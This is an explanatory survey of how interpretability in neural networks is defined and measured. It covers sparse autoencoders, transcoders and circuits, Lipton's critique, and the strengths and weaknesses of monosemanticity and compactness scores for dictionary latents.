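# Whether interpretability is one measurable quantity, and what happens when its measures are optimized

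## What is being measured when a network is called interpretable

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of machine-learning research that tries to work out how a trained neural network turns inputs into outputs by studying what happens inside it. A language model passes long lists of numbers from layer to layer. Nobody can read these lists directly, so researchers build tools that rewrite them in terms of things people recognize, such as Arabic script, a Polish surname, or an open quotation mark. Comparisons of these tools often end in a claim of the form "dictionary A is more interpretable than dictionary B". A dictionary is a set of patterns that can be added together in the right amounts to approximately rebuild the network's internal state.

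*DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026) scored two published dictionaries, each with about 16,000 entries, for the same layer of Gemma 3 270M, a small Google language model. Dictionary A got 77.3 and dictionary B got 71.7 on an automated interpretability score, which measures how well a language model can predict when an entry is active from a written description of it. But B's entries, added back together, accounted for 87.7 percent of the variation in the layer's activity, compared with 78.1 percent for A's. A researcher who reads entries one at a time would choose A, while one who needs the entries to add up to the layer's actual activity would choose B. Whether A is "more interpretable" therefore depends on what is being measured, and on whether interpretability is one quantity at all.

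### Neurons, dictionaries and circuits

Each layer of a neural network multiplies a list of numbers by a table of weights and then usually applies a simple nonlinear function such as ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. Each resulting number is the activation of one neuron. For a given input, the activations of a layer with *d* neurons form a point in a *d*-dimensional activation space, and any weighted mix of neurons is a direction in that space.

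Some neurons stand for one thing, but others are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, and finds no subtle likeness between cats and cars that would explain this. Polysemantic neurons also make the connections between layers harder to interpret, because when a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five, a single weight combines 25 connections.

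The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features (loosely, properties of the input) than it has neurons, so features share neurons. For example, InceptionV1 has a clean car detector in one layer, but in the next layer the car signal is spread over neurons that mostly detect dogs. Later layers can still distinguish cars from dogs as long as the two rarely appear together.

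*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example in which two neurons have to store three colors. Red has the direction $(1, 0)$, green $(-1/2, \sqrt{3}/2)$ and blue $(-1/2, -\sqrt{3}/2)$, spaced evenly around a circle. A dark red, with one-third of full red and nothing else, is stored as the point $(1/3, 0)$. So is a salmon pink made of full red, two-thirds green and two-thirds blue, because the green and blue cancel most of the red. The ambiguity goes away if at most two colors are active at once. Superposition works, then, when features are sparse, meaning that few of them are active on any one input. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) found that small networks learn such arrangements by themselves. With five features and two dimensions, a network kept only the two most important features when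 all of them were often active. When each feature was absent 90 percent of the time, the network stored all five, arranged as the corners of a pentagon.

Neurons can also become polysemantic without superposition. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, trained language models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, which rules superposition out, and still got polysemantic neurons. They explain this with an example of one on-off neuron and four equally common, mutually exclusive features, each of which calls for a different next word. If the neuron fires for only one feature, the model can assign probability 1 to the correct word for that feature, but must split probability evenly among three words otherwise, for an average loss of $\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.82$. If it fires for two features, the model always splits probability evenly between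 two words, which lowers the loss to $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$, so training favors the polysemantic neuron.

So Bricken and colleagues left the network as it was and trained a second, smaller one to translate it. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) takes a layer's activation vector $x$ and rewrites it as a sum of a few patterns from a large dictionary. Each pattern is a latent: it has an activation $f_i(x)$, which says how strongly it is present, and a direction that it adds to the sum. Training minimizes

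$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 \;+\; \lambda \sum_i |f_i(x)|.$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the original vector and the rebuilt one, $\hat{x}$. The second is a sparsity penalty, and the constant $\lambda$ sets how much accuracy the designer will give up for sparsity. In the color example, dark red and salmon rebuild the point $(1/3, 0)$ equally well, but the penalty is $1/3$ for dark red and $7/3$ for salmon, so the loss is lower for the reading "dark red" even if the network stored salmon.

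Bricken and colleagues trained a dictionary of 4,096 latents on the activations of 512 neurons in a one-layer language model. One latent is active on text in Arabic script. Such text makes up 0.13 percent of the training data but 81 percent of the tokens (words or pieces of words) on which the latent is active, and 98 percent of those on which it is strongly active. No single neuron does anything similar. Neither term of the loss measures whether a latent stands for a concept. Latents in sparse dictionaries often do, but this is an empirical finding and could fail to hold.

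An SAE describes the network's state at one point but not how the next step of the computation uses it. A transcoder approximates that step. In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) trained sparse networks to predict the output of an MLP (the block of neurons in each layer of a language model) from its input, with the same kind of penalty on active latents. The transcoder can then replace the block. One latent in a transcoder for GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, responds most to the word pieces "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", so it apparently responds to surnames from Poland and neighboring countries. Unlike with an SAE, the link between an earlier latent and a later one splits into two factors: how active the earlier latent is on this input, and a fixed number that comes from the weights and holds for every input. *Latent Planning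 Emerges with Scale* (2026) describes cross-layer transcoders, which also predict contributions to the outputs of all later MLPs.

A circuit is a set of linked units that carries out a given task in a model. Researchers draw it as nodes and edges. A simple example is the car detector in InceptionV1, which combines wheels at the bottom of its field of view with windows at the top. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) found a complete circuit in a small OpenAI model of Python code, which closes a string with the right kind of quotation mark. One neuron detects quotation marks, another distinguishes double from single, and an attention head (a component that moves information between positions in the text) finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges. Gao and colleagues tested such circuits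 by ablation, which means freezing nodes at their average activation. The model still did the task when they ablated every node outside the circuit, but performance collapsed when they ablated only the circuit.

### Lipton's objection

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) observed that papers often called models interpretable without defining the term. He reasoned that either everyone agreed on a definition that nobody had written down, or the term had no settled meaning and the claims were only quasi-scientific. His reading of the literature pointed to the second, and he described interpretability as "not a monolithic concept" but several.

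He argues in part that people ask for an interpretation when a model's test score leaves out something they care about. That may be whether the model will work in new conditions, whether it has found causes, or whether it is fair. His best example is a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia and rated patients with asthma as lower risk. This was true in the data, because hospitals treated those patients more aggressively. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to treat first would have removed the care that made the prediction true, and no accuracy figure would have revealed the problem.

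The other part sorts the properties that people had in mind. Lipton separates transparency, which is about how the model works, from post-hoc explanation, which is whatever useful information one can extract afterwards, such as a verbal justification or a list of similar cases. Transparency comes at three levels:

- Simulatability applies to the whole model. A person can take the input and the parameters and step through every calculation in reasonable time.
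- Decomposability applies to the parts. Each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning, as when a node in a decision tree reads "diastolic blood pressure over 150".
- Algorithmic transparency applies to training. One can prove, say, that the procedure converges to a unique solution.

A model can be interpretable in one of these senses but not another. Linear models have algorithmic transparency, which deep networks lack, but a linear model with thousands of inputs is not simulatable, and one with heavily engineered inputs is not decomposable. The popular claim that linear models are more interpretable is therefore neither true nor false until someone specifies a sense, so Lipton argues that any claim of interpretability should first fix a definition. The 2018 revision of *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* adds that the literature on post-hoc explanation had "dodged the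 issue of correctness" and sometimes just asked people which explanations they liked. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) uses the same three levels and repeats the objection that researchers still often treat interpretability as a single concept.

### Four properties and the people who need them

Claims about dictionaries and circuits mostly rest on four properties, which overlap with Lipton's list without matching it.

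Monosemanticity is the degree to which a unit (a neuron, a direction or a latent) responds to a single coherent concept. It is close to decomposability. People who act on single units need it. If a latent has a second meaning, an engineer who uses it to trigger an alarm will get false alarms, and one who steers a model by turning it up will get side effects. Monosemanticity is hard to score. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) points out that the usual automated scores can be as high for a latent with five unrelated meanings as for a latent with one, provided the description lists all five.

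Compactness is how little one has to write down to state an explanation. It can be measured by counting active latents per token (the average is known as L0), nodes and edges, or bits. It matters because someone has to read the explanation. Gao and colleagues spent about a researcher-day on each of the three small circuits they interpreted by hand, and a circuit a thousand times larger would take far more work. They use the average number of edges as their main measure of interpretability, but also call circuit size "only a proxy" for it. That seems right, since nine edges between unintelligible nodes would count the same as nine edges between clear ones.

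Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation describes what the model actually computes. Auditors need this property more than any other, as does anyone who would use the explanation to contest a decision. A stricter version, mechanistic faithfulness, requires the explanation to reproduce the model's intermediate steps as well as its outputs. For example, an explanation might say that the string-closing model counts quotation marks and closes with whichever kind has occurred an odd number of times. This would predict the model's outputs perfectly on short snippets but describe its steps incorrectly. Faithfulness may itself be several properties. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) reconstructs eight ways of measuring it and argues that the concept does not settle the choices on which they differ.

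The fourth property, simulatability, is how well a person, or a language model standing in for one, can predict the network's behavior from the explanation. This sense is looser than Lipton's, because nobody has to step through the arithmetic. Users and operators need simulatability because they must decide when to rely on a system and when to overrule it. It is also the property that most obviously depends on who the explanation is for. *A Framework for Generating Artificial Datasets to Validate Absolute and Relative Position* (2025) summarizes Zhou and Danks's view that interpretability always exists for an audience (engineers, users or the people a decision affects) and should be measured against that audience's goals.

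### What it would take for them to be one quantity

None of this proves that the four are separate quantities. Mercury and alcohol thermometers work differently, but both measure temperature. Sometimes the properties occur together. Gao and colleagues found a circuit of 7 nodes and 4 edges that tracks how deeply a Python list is nested by averaging a signal for open brackets over the preceding text. From that description, they correctly predicted that long lists would dilute the average and make the model close nested lists wrongly. The explanation was compact, faithful enough to expose a real flaw, and useful for predicting behavior on inputs they had not tried.

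For the one-quantity view to be right in general, three conditions would have to hold. The first is that the scores rank things alike. The standard check is a rank correlation, which ignores the sizes of the scores and compares only the orderings. Spearman's version is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)},$$

where $n$ is the number of items and $d$ is the difference between an item's two ranks. It runs from 1 for identical orderings to −1 for exactly opposite ones. Here are dictionaries A and B again, with a third from the same family and the layer's raw neurons. The simulation score is another test of predicting activations from a description. Ranks are in brackets.

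| | Automated interpretability score | Variation reproduced (%) | Simulation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dictionary A | 77.3 (1) | 78.1 (4) | 4.5 (1) |
| Third dictionary | 74.4 (2) | 83.4 (3) | 3.6 (3) |
| Dictionary B | 71.7 (3) | 87.7 (2) | 3.8 (2) |
| Raw neurons | 62.1 (4) | 100.0 (1) | 1.5 (4) |

The rank differences between the first two columns are 3, 1, 1 and 3. Their squares sum to 20, so $\rho = 1 - 120/60 = -1$, a complete reversal. Only two adjacent items swap places between the first and third columns, so $\rho = 0.8$. Four items are far too few to support a conclusion (two random orderings of four agree perfectly one time in 24), and the choice of items matters as much as their number. In the same tests by Bağcı and colleagues, an SAE with a different training method scored 80.7 and 94.3 on the first two columns, beating dictionary A on both. Adding more items like that one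 would raise the correlation.

The second condition is that any agreement between the measures has a common underlying cause. Two scores could agree only because they put the same passages to the same language model. Bricken and colleagues looked for an underlying quantity, hoping that the best dictionary would be the one that minimized the total information needed to describe the dictionary and the data together. This total did not generally track their own judgment of which latents made sense. Dictionaries with hundreds of latents active per token could score better than much sparser ones because they reconstructed the data so accurately. Bricken and colleagues relied instead on a combination of measures, including manual inspection.

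The third condition is that the agreement holds when someone optimizes one of the scores, since optimizing a proxy often makes it diverge from its target (a Goodhart effect). The networks with one active neuron at a time illustrate the risk, because they were as sparse as possible and their neurons were still polysemantic. A score that met only the first two conditions would still be good for comparing dictionaries that nobody had tuned to it, but it would be a poor training objective.

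## Scoring whether a unit stands for one concept

Monosemanticity is easy to define but hard to measure, mainly because nobody has a list of the concepts a language model uses. The definition also leaves four choices open, so two researchers can give the same dictionary different scores without either making a mistake.

Researchers have to choose which kind of unit to score. A neuron may be active on half of all tokens and a latent on one token in ten thousand, so the same random sample of text usually contains far more examples of the neuron being active. A difference between their scores can result from this imbalance alone.

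Anyone scoring whether a unit stands for one concept has to decide how narrowly to define a concept. In a dictionary for Pythia-160M, a small open language model, *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* found one latent that is active on "they" and another that is active on "he" and "she". A single latent active on all three words would be monosemantic if the concept is "third-person pronoun", but polysemantic if singular and plural pronouns count as different concepts.

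Anyone scoring a latent has to choose which activation strengths to include. Scorers commonly look only at the passages that activate the latent most. *ScopeSAE* (2026), for example, had a language model grade 100 latents per method from such passages. Weaker activations tend to fit a single concept less clearly, so a score based on top activations describes only the latent's clearest cases. In Paulo and Belrose's *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations* (2026), people doing a recognition task (described below) were right 78 percent of the time for the strongest activations and 64 percent overall.

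And they have to average over the dictionary. The usual choice is a plain mean, although latents contribute very unequally. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* defines the dominance of latent $i$ on input $x$ as its share of the total activation,

$$\rho_i(x) = \frac{|f_i(x)|}{\sum_j |f_j(x)|},$$

and calls its average over inputs the mean dominance, $\bar\rho_i$. Across dictionaries of 4,000 to 128,000 latents, the ten most frequently active latents supplied a median of 7.8 percent of the activation on an input. In a plain mean over 4,000 latents, those ten count for 0.25 percent.

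### Predicting activations from a description

Automated interpretability scores are the most widely used. Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI introduced them in 2023, with a procedure that *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* sets out in detail. GPT-4 sees five 64-token excerpts on which a neuron is most active, with the activations rounded to whole numbers from 0 to 10, and writes a description. It then gets only the description and predicts the activation on every token of new excerpts. The simulation score is the correlation between the real activations $a_t$ and the predicted ones $\hat a_t$:

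$$r = \frac{\sum_t (a_t-\bar a)(\hat a_t-\bar{\hat a})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t-\bar a)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t (\hat a_t-\bar{\hat a})^2}}.$$

It is 1 for perfect prediction and 0 for no relation. Of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, only about 1,000 reached 0.8.

Simulation is expensive, because the model has to output a number for every token. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, built a cheaper pipeline around yes-or-no questions. In detection, the judge reads a description and a passage and says whether the latent is active anywhere in the passage. In fuzzing, some tokens carry marks, and the judge says whether the marked tokens fit the description. One common summary is balanced accuracy,

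$$\text{BA} = \tfrac12\bigl(\Pr[\text{yes}\mid\text{active}] + \Pr[\text{no}\mid\text{inactive}]\bigr),$$

where guessing gives 0.5. Scoring 1.5 million latents this way costs about \$1,300, compared with about \$200,000 for earlier methods that used closed models.

The switch also dealt with simulation's bias toward broad descriptions. Suppose a latent is active on "stop" only in phrases like "don't stop" and "can't stop". Given the description "the word stop", a simulator marks every "stop" and can still get a high correlation. EleutherAI, an open-source research group, uses a similar example to show this bias. Yes-or-no questions let researchers count false alarms separately from misses.

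All of these scores depend on which passages the judge sees. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* considers a hypothetical latent that activates on mentions of Socrates and mentions of Los Angeles, which together make up 0.01 percent of tokens. A random sample of 100 tokens has a $0.9999^{100} \approx 0.99$ chance of containing no activations, and a sample of 10,000 still has a 37 percent chance. On a sample with no activations, a judge given the description "mentions of Socrates" answers "inactive" throughout and scores 100 percent, although the description leaves out half of what the latent does. Almost any other description of something rare would score equally well.

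Detection and fuzzing deliberately include passages on which the latent is active, so they can expose a bad description, at least when the meaning it misses is common. If half of the active passages mention Socrates and half mention Los Angeles, the description "Socrates" matches half of them and rejects all the inactive passages, so its balanced accuracy is 75 percent. If only one active passage in ten is about Los Angeles, its balanced accuracy is 95 percent. But neither test penalizes the latent for having a second meaning, since the description "Socrates or Los Angeles" scores 100 percent in both cases.

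*SAEExplainer* (2026) uses a test that doesn't rely on sampling. A language model reads the description and writes five texts that should activate the latent and five that should not, and the researchers run all ten through the network. This works even when the concept is rare, but it can miss other concepts that activate the same latent. If a latent responds to both Socrates and Los Angeles but its description mentions only Socrates, the model will write about Socrates, the latent will respond, and the test will not detect the response to Los Angeles.

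Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, found a cruder problem, which is that a rule can score well on fuzzing tests without using the description. In the tests stored on Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing latents, each active passage is a 17-token window centered on the strongest activation. The strongest activation falls on the ninth token in 91 percent of these passages. A rule that answers yes whenever the ninth token is marked reached a balanced accuracy of 0.979 over 500 latents of GPT-2 small, compared with 0.838 for the language models that read the descriptions. Chen had to reconstruct the marks from the pipeline's code. If the marks on the inactive passages are placed at random, the rule's score falls to 0.880.

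This does not mean the language models used the shortcut. They rarely followed it in the few items (16 per model) where it gave the wrong answer. On passages cut at random points, where the shortcut is useless, a commercial model called Jev reached a correlation of 0.331 when given the right descriptions and 0.013 when given shuffled ones, so the descriptions carry information. But the result undermines the habit of comparing a score with 0.5. Chen recommends also reporting the best score that a rule can get on the same passages without any description. A score of 0.84 looks much less impressive next to 0.98. The scores are also noisy. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) found that choices such as the text corpus moved them more than the type of SAE did, which matters for rankings.

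### Scores without a written description

A low automated score can mean that the latent is muddled or the description is poor. Paulo and Belrose add that people may recognize a pattern they cannot put into a sentence. They call a latent interpretable if a person can tell passages that activate it from passages that do not, without relying on a description.

Their main test is intruder detection. The judge sees five short passages, four of which activate the latent. The fifth activates some other latent, and the judge has to pick it out. Random guessing would give 20 percent accuracy. The four passages that activate the latent come from the same tenth of its activation range, and the score is the judge's average accuracy across all ten.

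On 105 latents from a small language model, people averaged 64 percent. A third of the latents scored over 80 percent and one in seven under 30 percent. Scores from Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a rank correlation of 0.83 with the human ones. Paulo and Belrose also checked how well several cheaper scores agree with human intruder detection:

| Score | Correlation with human intruder detection |
|---|---|
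| Example embedding | 0.78 |
| Fuzzing | 0.77 |
| Intruder detection by a language model | 0.75 |
| Detection | 0.48 |

Fuzzing agrees with human raters about as well as a language model does when given the raters' own task. This is good evidence for description-based scoring, or at least one form of it, although the raters were the paper's two authors, who knew the purpose of the test. Other work has also used human judgment as a direct measure, as in the ratings of neurons in SoLU, an architecture discussed later.

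Intruder detection penalizes latents with several meanings, an advantage that the correlations do not show. If a latent had five equally common meanings, all four of its passages would share a meaning in only one of 125 trials on average. Usually the passages would have little in common, so the intruder would not stand out, and no clever description could raise the score. However, all four passages have similar activation strength, so a latent that means Socrates when strongly active and Los Angeles when weakly active could pass every trial.

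Paulo and Belrose tested whether latents stand for a single on-or-off concept by asking a judge, Llama 3.1 70B, to find the odd one out among five passages. All five activated the latent, but one came from a different part of its activation range. If the latent stands for a single on-or-off concept, strong and weak activations should look alike, and the judge should be right about 20 percent of the time, by chance. Llama was right 51 percent of the time when four passages came from the top tenth of the range and one from the bottom. Latents that measure a degree of something could also produce this result, but then a strong passage among weak ones should be equally easy to spot, and Llama did worse than chance at that. They conclude that most latents are not both on-or-off and monosemantic.

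Example embedding is the cheap version. A small model turns each passage into a vector, and one measures whether a new active passage $q$ lies closer to known active passages $E^+$ than to inactive ones $E^-$:

$$\Delta = \operatorname*{mean}_{e \in E^+}\cos(q, e) \;-\; \operatorname*{mean}_{e \in E^-}\cos(q, e).$$

The signs are reversed for an inactive passage. The score summarizes how reliably these differences separate the two kinds of passage. The result depends heavily on the embedding model. Paulo and Belrose had to fine-tune theirs for the task, and without fine-tuning the correlation with human judgment was 0.42 instead of 0.78.

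### Scores from labels, embeddings and co-activation

If a dataset already has concept labels, one can skip the language-model judge. Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, start with a simple overlap measure. For each concept $i$ they take the set $T_i$ of the 80 units with the highest average activation, and then compute the share of units that all the concepts have in common:

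$$\frac{|T_1 \cap \dots \cap T_k|}{|T_1 \cup \dots \cup T_k|}.$$

When the concepts were four parts of speech, the overlap was about 38 percent for the neurons of Gemma 2 2B and about 18 percent for an SAE with 16,000 latents.

This treats a unit as shared even if it responds to each concept at a different strength. Their second score therefore compares whole distributions. Let $f_i$ be the distribution of a unit's activation on inputs with label $i$, $M$ the average of these distributions, and $H$ the entropy, which measures how spread out a distribution is. The Jensen-Shannon score is

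$$D = \sqrt{\frac{H(M) - \frac1k \sum_{i=1}^k H(f_i)}{\log_2 k}}.$$

The score $D$ is 0 if the unit behaves identically on every concept and 1 if its distributions for different concepts never overlap. For example, if an on/off unit is on for 90 percent of inputs with one of two labels and 10 percent of inputs with the other, then $H(M) = 1$ bit, each $H(f_i) \approx 0.47$, and $D \approx 0.73$. A layer's score is the mean over its units. On DBpedia, a set of encyclopedia entries in 14 classes, the layer score was 0.405 for Gemma's neurons, 0.621 for the SAE with 16,000 latents and 0.680 for one with 65,000.

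However, a unit can score high without standing for a single concept. A unit with activations near 1 on business news, 2 on sports and 3 on science would score close to 1 while responding to all three. Fereidouni and colleagues accept this and argue that such a unit can still count as monosemantic, because one can tell the concepts apart by activation strength. In their experiments, erasing a concept by damping only the activations that probably came from it worked better on SAE latents than on the original neurons in 38 of 40 comparisons. When they switched whole units off, the latents did better in only 19 of 40. So the score seems a reasonable guide for intervening on part of a unit's range, but not for switching the whole unit on or off.

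The Feature Monosemanticity Score also needs labels. *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (Filus and Pokuciński, 2026) describes it as using the change in a concept classifier's performance when latents are removed or added. If one latent carries the whole concept, removing it should lower performance a lot, and adding others should raise it only a little. Every label-based score misses concepts that aren't labeled. In a dataset that labels philosophers but not cities, the latent for Socrates and Los Angeles would appear to stand for one concept.

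The MonoSemanticity score needs no labels and has mostly served for images. An outside model, the encoder, turns each image $n$ into a vector $e_n$, and the score is the average similarity between the images that activate a latent:

$$\text{MS} = \frac{\sum_{n<m} w_{nm}\cos(e_n, e_m)}{\sum_{n<m} w_{nm}},$$

where the weight $w_{nm}$ is larger if both images activate the latent strongly. The trouble is that encoders differ in how similar they make everything. Filus and Pokuciński measured the average similarity between arbitrary images and got 0.52 for the encoder CLIP, 0.33 for BLIP2 and 0.07 for DINOv3. A latent that responded to images at random would therefore score about 0.52 with CLIP and 0.07 with DINOv3. The scores of real latents followed the same order. A MonoSemanticity score means little without the name of the encoder, and a comparison across encoders means almost nothing.

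To avoid the encoder, Filus and Pokuciński propose the Tversky score, which describes each image by the set $B_n$ of latents that are active on it. A latent counts as active if it exceeds its own average from training. The similarity of two images is

$$\frac{|B_n \cap B_m|}{|B_n \cap B_m| + \alpha\,|B_n \setminus B_m| + \beta\,|B_m \setminus B_n|},$$

with $\alpha = \beta = 1$, and a latent's score is the average over pairs of images that activate it. If one bird picture activates latents for wings, beak, feathers and sky, and another activates wings, beak, feathers and branch, they share three latents and differ in two, for a similarity of 3/5. The idea is that a latent for wings will keep appearing in the same company, while one with several meanings will not.

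With DINOv3, whose vectors distort similarity least, the two scores had a rank correlation above 0.75 in 16 of 18 dictionaries. Where they disagreed, the Tversky score sometimes looked more sensible. For example, a latent that responded to animals, textures, boats and food had a Tversky score of 0.05, while one that responded to islands and musical instruments had a score of 0.12. The MonoSemanticity score was higher for the first latent, even though it mixed more concepts.

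But a latent can stand for one concept without regularly firing alongside the same other latents. A latent for the color red might respond to fire engines, tomatoes and sunsets, which have little else in common, and would get a low score even though its concept is coherent. The score also depends on the other latents in the dictionary, so changing them can change a latent's score even if the latent itself stays the same.

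### Ranking strong, middling and weak activations

*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* proposes Dominance-Aware Monosemanticity Evaluation (DAME), which changes how one chooses passages, writes descriptions and averages the results. The procedure is as follows:

1. Keep the latents that are active in at least 80 passages, rank them by mean dominance and sample 20 from each quarter of the ranking.
2. For each latent, give a language model the 20 passages with the strongest activation, without the activation values. It writes a description of at most 15 words.
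3. From the remaining passages, form groups of 20 with high, middle and low activation.
4. Give a judge the description and one passage from each group, and have it rank the three. After 20 such questions, the latent's score $s_i$ is the share that the judge got entirely right. Guessing gives one in six.
5. Report the mean for each quarter, or a single mean weighted by dominance, $\sum_i \bar\rho_i s_i / \sum_i \bar\rho_i$.

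Every question now includes passages on which the latent is active, so the judge can no longer succeed by always answering "inactive". But DAME can exclude rare latents. With the settings that the paper gives as typical, a run covers 1,600 passages of 16 tokens, so a latent active on 0.01 percent of tokens would appear two or three times, and the 80-passage filter would remove it. The word limit also does not force a single concept, since "Socrates or Los Angeles" takes four words.

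The researchers tested DAME on 80 synthetic latents. For each, they wrote a wrong description that was right about when the latent is active but swapped high and middle activation. DAME scored the correct description higher for all 80, compared with 67 for a score based on predicting activation in bins and at most 22 for yes-or-no scores. This is close to a test of whether DAME does what it was built to do, because yes-or-no questions contain almost no information about activation strength. If a latent stands for a clean on-or-off concept, its high and middle passages should look alike, as Paulo and Belrose reasoned. Even a judge with a perfect description would then have to guess which was which, and would get about half the questions right. DAME can therefore give low scores to the latents that best fit the original idea of monosemanticity.

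The main finding concerns dominant latents. Over more than 600 SAEs, the quarter of latents with the highest dominance averaged 61.8 percent, against 64.1 percent for the rest. The difference varied with the type of SAE, meaning mostly the way it enforces sparsity:

| Type of SAE | Top quarter (%) | Difference from the rest (points) | Median L0 as a share of the layer's dimension (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
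| BatchTopK | 61.5 | −5.9 | 5 |
| TopK | 59.2 | −5.1 | 7 |
| Matryoshka | 61.6 | −4.0 | 5 |
| PAnneal | 67.1 | −3.2 | 21 |
| Standard ReLU | 60.5 | −1.1 | 33 |
| JumpReLU | 58.7 | +1.1 | 53 |
| Gated | 60.8 | +1.7 | 127 |

The deficit is largest where few latents are active at once and disappears where many are. The paper's explanation is that a typical Gated SAE here has more active latents per token than the layer has dimensions, so no latent dominates. In synthetic data with controlled sparsity, the deficit was largest for JumpReLU.

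Several checks support the finding. Dominant latents are active more often, but a deficit of about 2 points remained after the researchers matched them with other latents of similar frequency. On synthetic data with known concepts, which required no language-model judge, 71 of 105 SAEs had a significant deficit. Other results suggest that the deficit is not universal. In the SAEs that the researchers trained on GPT-2 small, dominant latents scored 2.7 points higher than the rest. In three larger Qwen3 models, only 42 to 50 percent of SAEs had a deficit, no more than expected by chance, although 75 percent did in Gemma 2 9B.

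The overall effect is also small. A plain mean over the four quarters is 63.5 percent, and even if the top quarter supplied 90 percent of all activation, the weighted mean would be about 62.0. For BatchTopK the two means are 65.9 and 62.1, a gap that could reverse a close comparison. So the choice of average matters little except for the sparsest dictionaries. Dominance is also a share of activation, and a latent can activate strongly but have little effect on the model's output.

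### Shared descriptions and untrained networks

The scores so far test one latent at a time. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, examined how many latents share a description, using 722 latents from Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 70M that human experts had labeled. The latents had 235 different labels, and 82.1 percent of them shared a label with at least one other latent. The label "plural nouns" covered 101 latents in 18 places across the two models.

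McCann also expresses this in bits. Picking one latent out of $N$ takes $\log_2 N$ bits, and if $n_a$ latents share label $a$, the labels supply

$$I = \log_2 N - \sum_a \frac{n_a}{N}\log_2 n_a.$$

Here, a label supplies 6.65 of the 9.50 bits needed to identify a latent, which leaves the reader choosing among about seven latents on average. Detection scores cannot reveal this ambiguity, because a label like "plural nouns" scores high if it correctly predicts when a latent is active, however many other latents it fits.

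McCann's remedy, the discrimination score, compares a latent $f$ with the $k$ latents $g$ that are active on the most similar texts. The judge $J$ reads the description of $f$ and rates a text $t^+$ that activates only $f$ and a text $t^-$ that activates only $g$:

$$S = \frac1k\sum_{g} \Pr\bigl[J(t^+) > J(t^-)\bigr].$$

A description that fits both latents equally well gets about 0.5. McCann has not yet run this test on a dictionary.

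The 82.1 percent is not a rate of polysemanticity, since all 101 latents could respond to plural nouns and nothing else. Pooling two models and many layers also inflates the figure, because each layer probably has some latent for plurals. Pooling does not explain all of the repetition, though, since ten latents labeled "she" came from a single place. McCann grants that some of the repetition may be harmless, and a dictionary can also split one concept among latents that respond in different contexts (feature sharding, covered later). The collisions matter most for claims such as "the model uses its plural-noun latent to do this", because they do not identify which latent is meant.

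Another control tests whether high scores require a trained network. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) replaced the trained weights of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters with random numbers of the same mean and variance. They then trained SAEs on the randomized models and scored 100 latents from each SAE by fuzzing. For the largest model, the scores for the trained and random networks overlapped. Scores fell to near chance only in a further control, which gave every token a new random vector each time it occurred.

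A high average score is therefore no evidence that an SAE has found something the model learned. The score may still be right about monosemanticity, because a random network turns the same word into the same vector, and a latent that responds only to that word stands for one thing, even if that thing is not very interesting. Heap and colleagues suggest that SAEs may be faithfully describing the simple computation that a random network performs. The scores sometimes separate trained networks from random ones. Bricken and colleagues found a clear gap in a one-layer model, and Heap and colleagues found that random networks scored relatively low at the smallest Pythia sizes.

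The latents did differ in a way that fuzzing does not measure. Heap and colleagues calculated how widely each latent's activation was spread over different tokens. The spread grew from layer to layer in the trained networks, as expected if later layers represent more abstract concepts. It stayed low in the random networks, where most latents activated mainly on one or a few tokens.

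## Measuring compactness

A dictionary in which every latent stands for exactly one concept can still be unusable. If a thousand latents are active on one word, an explanation of that word has a thousand terms. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* therefore treats having few active latents per input as a separate requirement from monosemanticity. Researchers measure compactness by counting latents, circuit nodes and edges, or bits, and each count depends on what they treat as a single part.

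### Latents, nodes and edges

L0, the average number of active latents per token, can be measured without a judge and takes almost no compute. But it counts a barely active latent as much as a dominant one, which matters more in sparser dictionaries. For GPT-2 small, *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* found that lower L0 went with a more uneven distribution of activation in 17 of 18 combinations of width and SAE type. L0 also ignores the size of the dictionary. A lookup table with one entry for every state the layer can be in would have an L0 of 1.

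Grouping latents also changes L0. In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) trained dictionaries whose entries are blocks of several directions, where each block is active or inactive as a whole. In InceptionV1, individual neurons and SAE latents respond to curves within a narrow range of orientations, while one block covered every orientation. Grouping reduces the number of active parts, but a reader now has to know where in the block the activation lies.

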